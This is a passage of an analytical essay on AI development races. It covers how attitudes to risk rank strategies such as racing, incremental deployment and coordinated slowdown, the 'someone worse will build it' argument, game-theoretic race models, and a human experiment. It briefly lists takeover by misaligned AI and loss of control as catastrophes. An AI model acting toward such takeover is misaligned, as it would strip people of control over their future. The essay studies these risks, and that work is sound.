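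St. Jules adds that this kind of risk aversion favours whatever is already happening when the status quo is the baseline. In the worked example, whichever of the four active strategies the actor is already following, every alternative scores below zero. If a company's default is racing, switching to incremental deployment changes the four payoffs by −20, −40, +30 and +10, which gives a score of −20. If its default is incremental deployment, switching to racing scores −10.

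Campaigners face the same problem. If they take a racing company's plan as given and persuade it to slow down, they count the loss of any good future that racing would have brought as a harm they caused. Aversion to risk in the difference they make can therefore keep a race going, even though it sounds cautious.

St. Jules proposes several repairs. One is to score the action against the default, then subtract the score of the default against the action. With squared probabilities, the weights on good and bad results then balance exactly, and the score is twice the expected difference. The actor no longer chooses dominated gambles, but only because it has become risk-neutral. With some curved utility functions, an actor using this two-way measure can still choose a dominated gamble, though it now errs by being too bold.

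Another repair gives less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains, for instance by taking the arctangent of the difference. This weakens the bias towards inaction, because a small chance of disaster can no longer outweigh everything else, but it makes the dominance problem worse. In "Swap and sweeten", A scores arctan(10), about 1.47, while B can never score more than about 0.79, so the person would choose A however large x is.

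The baseline can also change. If it is the option with the highest expected value, a risk-averse actor will never move away from it, because no alternative has a higher average and any that differs adds risk. If it is a fixed outcome, such as the worst possible one, the actor subtracts the same number from every result, which amounts to ordinary risk aversion about outcomes. A random choice among the available options seems a more neutral baseline, but its value varies between states, and a dominated option can still come out ahead. These baselines can also make the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available, unless the baseline is a fixed outcome that is the same for every set of options.

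The fix that best withstands the objection is to sort each option's results from worst to best before comparing them. The actor then compares an option's worst result with the default's worst, its second-worst with the default's second-worst, and so on. An option that dominates another does at least as well at every step, so it always gets the higher score. In "Swap and sweeten", A adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so the person chooses B.

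Applied to the worked example, with squared probabilities and standing aside as the default, sorting gives these scores:

| Strategy | State-by-state score | Score after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental deployment | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Racing (and early deployment) | 15 | 15 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 8.75 | 15 |
| Pivotal act | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Standing aside | 0 | 0 |

After sorting, the pivotal act moves above standing aside, as dominance requires, and the slowdown ties with racing. St. Jules admits that sorting gives up some of the original appeal, because the difference a person makes seems to depend on what would have happened in the same circumstances without them. Sorting credits the slowdown with the tolerable world that careful rivals would have built anyway.

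## How does "someone worse will build it" change the ranking?

In all the rankings so far, a rival's controlled AI has a value of 40, a mediocre but tolerable future. People who want to race usually expect something much worse. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that they should build it first because whoever otherwise would is more reckless or has worse aims.

### Who has argued this way

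In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. By the end of that year both men had helped found OpenAI.

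Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, which justifies its work in a similar way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, describes building a technology the company considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in near-human-level systems, so safety researchers need access to the largest models. This second reason would hold even if every rival were just as careful.

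American politicians and investors apply the argument to China, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan says it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says the greatest single risk of AI is that China will dominate it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential forecast of AI's next decade, thinks "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

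Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is "reckless". He now wants developers to improve their models more slowly.

These speakers don't all mean the same thing by "worse". A careless rival is more likely to lose control of its AI, while a rival with bad aims might control its AI perfectly and use it to rule everyone else.

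### The weapons scientist and the engineer

Philosophers were examining this kind of excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. The main example in Jonathan Glover's "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975) is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly points out that somebody else will do it otherwise. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or a guard at Belsen, since somebody can always be found for the job.

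Glover judges an act by its total consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. He also doesn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?" Asking this without considering how other people will behave can lead to terrible decisions. A state in a nuclear stand-off might decide to disarm, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

Glover recommends looking for side effects instead. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the person who takes the job probably would not have done. A refusal on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job planning to work slowly must deceive colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of life. Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter, and that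 an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept. The head of a leading AI company is in the opposite position, because other developers, investors and governments are watching.

Another response, which Glover takes from a speech by the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, is to let evil come into the world but refuse to bring it oneself. Someone who accepts this principle won't race, however bad the rival is. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that the refuser can avoid doing wrong.

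*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies the excuse to career choice. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had the job would save nine. By taking the job, the worker saves only one additional life a week. The same comparison can make a harmful job look good. Suppose an altruistic engineer works for a petrochemical company and gives away much of the salary. If a replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, nobody is worse off because the engineer took the job, and the people who receive the donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that the possible victims of climate change would ask the engineer to take the job if they understood the situation.

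MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another owner would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

Replacement is straightforward in these cases because an employer has a set number of posts to fill. The number of frontier AI companies isn't fixed, so a new one may add to the race without replacing anyone. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that MacAskill co-founded, also came to put less weight on replaceability. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a journalist who covers neglected social issues and whose stories very likely wouldn't get written by anyone else. Similarly, an unusually careful AI company may do safety research that wouldn't otherwise get done, but it may also speed up the race in a way that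 wouldn't otherwise happen.

### The ranking with a worse rival

In the worked example, a lower rival value reduces the value of every future in which restraint fails and a rival's AI prevails, which matters under every attitude to risk. It also lowers the baseline against which a difference-making actor measures its impact, so racing looks to that actor like a bigger improvement.

The table shows scores for two lower values of w. At w = 0, life under the rival's AI is as bad as permanent catastrophe, and at w = −40 it is worse. The table omits the difference-making column for w = 0 because standing aside is then worth 0 in every state, so the difference-making scores are the same as the outcome-averse ones.

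| Strategy | Risk-neutral, w = 0 | Risk-neutral, w = −40 | Outcome-averse, w = 0 | Outcome-averse, w = −40 | Difference-making, w = −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing (and early deployment) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Incremental deployment | 40 | 35 | 26.25 | 21.25 | 32.5 |
| Pivotal act | 40 | 40 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 32.5 | 22.5 | 16.25 | −1.25 | 18.75 |
| Standing aside | 0 | −20 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

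The argument doesn't change a risk-neutral actor's top choice, because racing already ranked first at w = 40. A worse rival only widens racing's lead over incremental deployment from 5 points to 15. Learning that the rival is better than expected would matter more to this actor, because the slowdown would rank first if w were above 70.

Lowering w can change which option an outcome-averse actor prefers. At w = 40, it preferred incremental deployment, then the slowdown, then racing. At w = 0, the slowdown falls to fourth place, and incremental deployment stays narrowly ahead of racing. At w = −40, racing is first, although its score is still 25. The slowdown drops most because a refused slowdown now ends in the worst future in the table, and this actor gives the worst result seven sixteenths of the weight.

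Racing outranks incremental deployment once w falls to about −13, which would mean that an outcome-averse actor should race only if the rival's success is worse than extinction. But this result depends on averaging over the even chance of being overtaken. Treating that chance as a gamble lowers incremental deployment's score at w = 0 from 26.25 to 22.5, and racing then takes the lead once w falls to about 11. An outcome-averse actor still has no reason to race if the rival's success is worth 40, but the choice is nearly even if it is worth close to 0.

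For an actor averse to risk in the difference it makes, racing's score rises from 15 at w = 40 to 25 at w = 0 and 35 at w = −40. The race leads to the same futures in each case, and only the comparison with standing aside changes. Racing moves back ahead of incremental deployment when w falls to about −13, or to about 23 if being overtaken counts as a gamble.

The pivotal act changes even more, from −2.5 at w = 40 to 32.5 at w = −40. Most of the change comes from the state in which alignment is easy and rivals fight back, where the act ends in permanent catastrophe. That catastrophe counts as a loss of 40 when the rival's future is worth 40, and as a gain of 40 when the rival's future is worth −40.

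### Would the rival build it anyway?

Altman was nearly certain in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is. Karpf also doubts that the AI industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

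Even if somebody is sure to build powerful AI eventually, it doesn't follow that a particular rival will race whatever the actor does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race and that the actor's restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to do so. An actor that races may convince its rivals that they must race to protect themselves, or that an agreement is hopeless, so its belief that they will race can be self-fulfilling.

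In 2025, they also doubted that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models had downloadable weights. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed it pursuing such a race. That evidence is now more than a year old, and political talk of a race has continued. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, applauds a series of posts in which President Trump treated AI as a contest with a winner.

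So far, the worked example has assumed a one-half chance that rivals would join a slowdown. The ranking depends on this chance, and the next table shows how high it must be for the slowdown to score as well as racing.

| Rival value | Risk-neutral | Outcome-averse | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 43% | 65% |
| 0 | 77% | 62% | 62% |
| −40 | 82% | 73% | 68% |

An outcome-averse actor that fears its rival needs a much higher chance that the rival will cooperate before it prefers a slowdown, because a failed slowdown leaves it under that rival's rule. The chance a difference-making actor needs hardly changes, because it counts a failed slowdown as zero however bad the rival is. The relevant chance is the one after the actor has shown restraint, offered inspections and bargained, which may be higher than before.

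### Would it build it as soon?

Standing aside gives more time for safety research, regulation and diplomacy if the rival would take years longer without the actor's competition, but very little if the rival is only months behind.

The same question matters for an actor that deploys incrementally. When the chance of being overtaken is treated as a gamble, an outcome-averse actor with w at 40 prefers incremental deployment to racing even if the rival is certain to overtake it in the case where alignment is easy and rivals won't slow down. With w at 0, the actor prefers incremental deployment only if the chance of being overtaken in that case is below about 38%, and with w at −40 only if it is below about 20%. The actor's estimate of how far behind the rival is can therefore matter as much as its opinion of the rival's character.

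### How much worse would the result be?

If the rival would govern tolerably but often loses control of its AI, the rival value w falls from 40 towards 0, the value of permanent catastrophe. It falls below 0 only if the rival would keep control and use its AI to make a future worse than extinction. So the complaint that other companies care less about safety can't justify a w of −40, which requires something like the permanent tyranny that American writers fear from China.

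A negative w also implies that the actor should hope the rival's safety work fails, which people who make the argument rarely mention. When alignment is hard, the rival loses control and the result is worth 0. Giving the rival a reliable method of controlling its AI would turn that 0 into w, so sharing safety research helps the world a great deal if w is 40 and makes things worse if w is −40. Anthropic said in 2023 that it published a steady stream of safety research but generally not its work on making models more capable. A company would do that if it thought a rival's controlled AI was better than a rival's uncontrolled one.

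In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be, and how it would produce military domination, given that factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

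Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A Chinese planner who expects an American victory to mean permanent subordination also has a negative w, and so can make the same argument for racing. Several companies have already made the argument. Altman made it about Google, and OpenAI is now one of the rivals that a newer company must judge when it decides whether to leave the frontier to others.

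Each side in a race can sincerely believe that a rival's victory would be worse, and if each is thinking only of its own interests, both can be right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate this self-interested case for racing from a moral one, which requires that the actor's victory be much better for the world than the rival's. At most one side can be right about that. If both make the moral claim with equal confidence, an observer should give that confidence little weight and look for other evidence, such as whether courts, voters or inspectors could restrain the winner.

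The mirror also affects the odds of winning. If losing the race gives the same result as standing aside, a risk-neutral actor with w at −40 values racing at −20 plus 70 times its chance of winning. That comes to 15 in an even race, well below the 35 for incremental deployment, and racing matches incremental deployment only when the chance of winning is about 79%. A terrible rival makes winning more valuable, but it also makes a race the actor might lose much more frightening.

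### Does joining the race speed it up?

People who enter the race to build AI more safely are assuming that their entry doesn't make everyone else hurry. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, saying it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating dangerous technologies. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but used it for safety research and began to deploy it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

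Critics doubt that such restraint lasts. One argument, summarised on the page for the Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, is that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) responds to the general worry by arguing that, in a world with many capable developers, how people build AI matters enormously, because safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back can all reduce the danger.

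Each company may think its own effect on the pace is too small to matter. In a story by Glover, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. If ten companies together cut the time available for safety research by a year, each is similarly responsible for part of that loss, even if nobody can detect its share.

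The worked example leaves all of this out because it holds the racer's chance of success at 50% however fast everyone races. If the extra hurry lowers that chance, a risk-neutral actor would rank racing below incremental deployment once the chance falls below 45% with w at 40, or below 35% with w at −40. A worse rival therefore justifies more haste, but an unrestrained race could go past the point where the haste is justified.

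### Can a lead buy safety?

Many people who want to lead the race say they would use the lead to slow down near the finish and make the system safe. The racing row does not account for this, since racing is worth 0 whenever alignment is hard. If an early finisher had even a one-in-ten chance of turning its lead into the best future when alignment is hard, an outcome-averse actor would rank racing first when w is 40, narrowly ahead of incremental deployment.

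Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that racers can do this. Much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when the result is bad. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI or use it in their work before a stronger one arrives. Racers may also lose their lead, since most AI companies could not stop a well-resourced government from stealing their models, and a rival that fears defeat might sabotage data centres or attack them with missiles.

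The people who hold the lead may also become less careful. MacAskill considers an altruist who takes a high-paying job to give the money away and gradually adopts the outlook of selfish colleagues. To guard against this, he suggests announcing one's intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or making a legally binding promise. A careful AI company faces similar pressure from investors and customers. Its promises about when it will stop are more reliable if outsiders can check and enforce them.

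### The case against racing, and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing isn't in any actor's interest, even the likely winner's. They list five catastrophes that rapid development could bring: a takeover by misaligned AI, world domination by whoever controls aligned AI, a preventive war, a cascade of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. Preventing the others also takes laws, treaties and institutions, which change slowly no matter how capable AI is.

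They then revise the payoffs of the racers' prisoner's dilemma. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about whether a lead brings dominance lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, while the side left behind still gets 0. The benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Restraint is then the best response to restraint, but racing is still the best response to racing, which makes the game a stag hunt.

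The last revision matters most. After the first two, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back (3 each) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a cautious government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of their numbers. Taken literally, though, their final figures favor restraint for a risk-neutral actor if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds one third. A defender of racing can accept the argument about danger and still deny that cooperation is worth 5, or that the rival is likely enough to cooperate.

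Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They concede that if nations can't agree to cooperate, racing is one of the few ways left to protect themselves. Another is deterrence, and they discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They think it might provide more time, but it could also lead to nuclear war if a state mistook an ordinary data centre for a forbidden one.

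Supporters of racing can also reply that safety researchers need frontier systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing everything down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this, but answer that slower development still leaves more time for safety research at any given level of capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's best answer to the fear of a worse rival may be their doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another. Perhaps no single step in capability is enough, and an actor might need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. If so, the careful side can avoid the bad future without finishing first, as long as it stays close enough that the rival can't dominate it. Bauschard similarly thinks democracies need enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. One objection is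 that AI which speeds up its own development might turn a gap of a few months into a gap of fifteen levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the leader is also most likely to lose control of its AI during such a sudden acceleration.

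## Does risk attitude still matter when rivals are racing?

The worked example fixes the rivals' behaviour in advance. Real rivals respond to one another, and each faces the same choice. A developer that would happily go slowly on its own may cut corners for fear that a rival will. A race can therefore look reckless even when none of the developers in it is reckless.

### Trading safety for speed

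Most later models build on the AI race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

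Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut lowers its expected payoff by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that safety level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

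If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete.

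The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column, although a team on its own would choose full safety. The risk is lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own. But when enmity is 0.5, the risk is lower if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams don't always add danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

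In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a small lead only improves the odds. They find that letting two states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead greatly improves the odds. In their main simulation, openness becomes the more dangerous option when a lead of 0.1 in the score gives about a 65% chance of winning. When that chance is lower, openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

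They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### When to stop

Teams in these models choose their safety once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other over time. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. While either firm continues, a disaster that ends all profits can strike at a hazard rate λ, which never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Both firms maximise expected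 discounted profit, so they are risk-neutral.

Scaling for a little longer raises all of a firm's future profits by some proportion but also puts all of them at risk. The firm therefore stops when the proportional gain falls to the chance of disaster. For example, it would not scale for another month if doing so would raise profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of disaster.

The firm calculates this gain as if its rival's technology were fixed, although the rival is advancing too. That makes scaling look more profitable than it is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows by about half with each unit. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, the paper's formulas imply that both stop after about 1 unit, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If the firm with better technology gets a larger share, the leading firm stops after 1.9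 to 3.5 units, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster by then.

The firms do at least stop, because each can see what the other does. A firm that halts at the upper limit knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone.

If a firm learns late that its rival has stopped, it keeps advancing in the meantime, and the firm that stopped loses profit while the danger continues. With a long enough delay, each firm does best to race for as long as the other does, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist. The delay must be very long. In an example where racing brings disaster after 1 unit of time on average, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units.

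Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop do more harm. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, and news takes 2 units on average to arrive. With the same figures, if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria. Above 17%, the firms usually stop, and at 50% the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth about eight and a half times as much as racing in this example. If it were worth less, each firm would need to be more confident that its rival is rational.

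Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse until the delay becomes very short. A firm that was ready to stop at an agreed moment may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and the faster the news arrives, the less it loses by waiting. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, the joint stop fails once the average delay falls below 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

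A careful firm may therefore race because it can't tell whether its rival is careful. The firm's own attitude to risk matters less than its belief about the rival's.

### Does a greater danger slow the race?

*Racing to Ruin* finds that a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner, but this result assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the technology already built remains dangerous, a firm should consider only how much risk further scaling would add. In that case, a uniformly higher hazard lengthens the race, because firms already in great danger have less to lose.

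A second model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm racing at full speed, and disaster threatens only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety does. Whether the firms pace depends on a suitable average of the hazard that a race would create. In one example, a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own technology and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's, and safety moves at half of full speed. If the average hazard is below 0.5, pacing can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but both firms always racing is not.

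Secrecy narrows the middle range. Laboratories often have stronger models in-house than they have released, so rivals may not discover for months that one has stopped holding back. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in this example, the formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing only if they see each other's progress within about 0.6 units of time, about half the average time before a race ends in disaster.

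Two firms that care only about profit may hold back if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it. Because the catastrophe enters a player's payoff whether it deploys or waits, its severity doesn't affect when either player deploys. A worse catastrophe only widens the range in which they deploy despite a negative expected value, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Smaller warning disasters don't help either, because the prize for being first remains.

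In the worked example, racing and standing aside both score 0 when alignment is hard, so that case doesn't affect their ranking. This remains true when the player's risk attitude changes. Suppose that without a catastrophe, racing gives an even chance of 100 or 0, and waiting gives a certain 30. A risk-averse player who squares the probabilities scores racing at 25 and waiting at 30, so it waits, while a risk-neutral player races. Now suppose both options also carry a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. The risk-averse player's scores fall to 6.25 and 7.5, and the ranking is unchanged. Risk attitude still matters because it affects how the player weighs the chance of losing the race.

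The argument fails if the player's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, each firm can also expect its rival to respond. So whether a greater danger deters anyone depends mostly on whether a rival would notice restraint and return it.

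Tan suggests two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys unsafely liable for the damage to everybody. The other is to share the winner's prize, which leaves less to race for.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the haste comes from the prize. In the paper, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and have a 4% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the racing figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations.

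At the racing pace, one more month of delay would remove about 8.3 points of hazard. A laboratory that discounts the future at 0.25% a month, as Gan's do, should accept the delay if it removes at least 0.25 points. If the laboratory counts only its own third of the harm, that threshold rises to 0.75 points. The remaining gap, from 0.75 to 8.3, arises because a slower laboratory loses customers to the other two. Gan estimates that this competition explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if racing carries only a 25% risk. Neglect of the harm to rivals explains the rest.

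In Gan's model, a single laboratory that adopts the slower pace achieves much less than a rule that binds all three laboratories, because its rivals slow down only partway. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, does not slow the race in the model, because it sets up safety audits but does not limit speed.

### Where risk attitude comes in

None of these models varies the competitors' risk aversion. Gan's inputs include a discount rate but no measure of risk aversion. Fudenberg and Koh stress that the firms in their model take excessive risks despite being patient and risk-neutral. They mention work by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) on regulating firms that differ in risk aversion, but that work does not model competition.

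The closest analysis is a variation by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which states differ in how much a disaster would harm them. They suggest that democracies have more to lose because they take more care to avoid casualties in war. The race is safer when states have more to lose on average. But a state with more to lose cuts its safety when it faces a rival with less to lose, so its caution depends partly on its opponent.

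The variation changes the size of the loss without changing the attitude to risk, but in a model with only three outcomes the two changes have the same effect. Both work by changing the enmity e, which is the gap in utility between one's own victory and a rival's, divided by the gap between one's own victory and disaster. A worse disaster lowers e, and so does a concave utility function, because it moves the middle outcome, a rival's victory, closer to the best one.

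In the worked example, a rival's controlled AI is worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a risk-neutral team has an enmity of 0.6. For a risk-averse team whose utility is the square root of the value, a rival's victory has 63% of the utility of its own victory, so enmity is 0.37. In the two-team version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 1 and all capabilities public, this difference lowers the chance of disaster from 48% to 32%. If the rival's AI is worth 0, however, the outcomes have only two possible values, so enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 67% whatever the teams' attitude to risk.

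Risk attitude also affects how much trust an actor needs before it will hold back. Suppose that the actor has one rival, exactly as capable as itself, and each decides whether to race or hold back. The values are those of the worked example:

- If both hold back, the world is worth 65.
- If one races, it wins. The world is worth 100 to the racer and 40 to the other if alignment is easy, and 0 to both if it is hard.
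- If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and a hard alignment problem again means 0 for both.

If its rival holds back, a risk-neutral actor scores 65 by holding back and 50 by racing. If its rival races, it scores 20 by holding back and 35 by racing. Squaring the probabilities to represent risk aversion leaves the 65 unchanged and lowers the other three to 25, 10 and 13.75. Under either attitude, the best reply is to do whatever the rival does, as in the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. The same is true for an actor averse to risk in the difference it makes. Risk aversion alone therefore can't rule out a race.

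The table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before the actor does as well by holding back as by racing.

| Rival value | Risk-neutral | Outcome-averse | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 20% | 49% |
| 0 | 63% | 45% | 45% |
| −40 | 70% | 59% | 52% |

An outcome-averse actor that thinks a rival's AI would be tolerable holds back if there is at least a 20% chance that the rival will too, while a risk-neutral actor needs a 50% chance. Two outcome-averse actors that know this about each other should find it fairly easy to avoid a race. If each actor regards the other's victory as worse than catastrophe, both types need much more reassurance, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 11. All these percentages are lower than in the earlier table for a coordinated slowdown because that table assumed that a racer always wins, and an actor that might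 lose has less reason to race.

### What people did in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether cautious people behave differently in a race. Paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step, while an Unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

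Unsafe moves also carried a risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. This risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and nearly 2,900 decisions.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Participants with a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60%. Participants' risk attitudes, measured with a standard choice among gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

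In the fullest models, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round. Participants whose first move was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The researchers looked at race position only after their registered predictions had failed, so the analysis was exploratory. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant when the model included each participant's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with more Unsafe play by those who were ahead.

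The setup also differs from the race models because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Participants therefore had more reason to be careful than the firms in the models, who push part of the harm onto their rivals, yet many chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. But nobody in the experiment could harm a bystander, and people may behave better when they can. The experiment does support the models in that participants responded more reliably to what their opponent had just done than to the size of the risk or their own taste for it.

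### Pausing from behind

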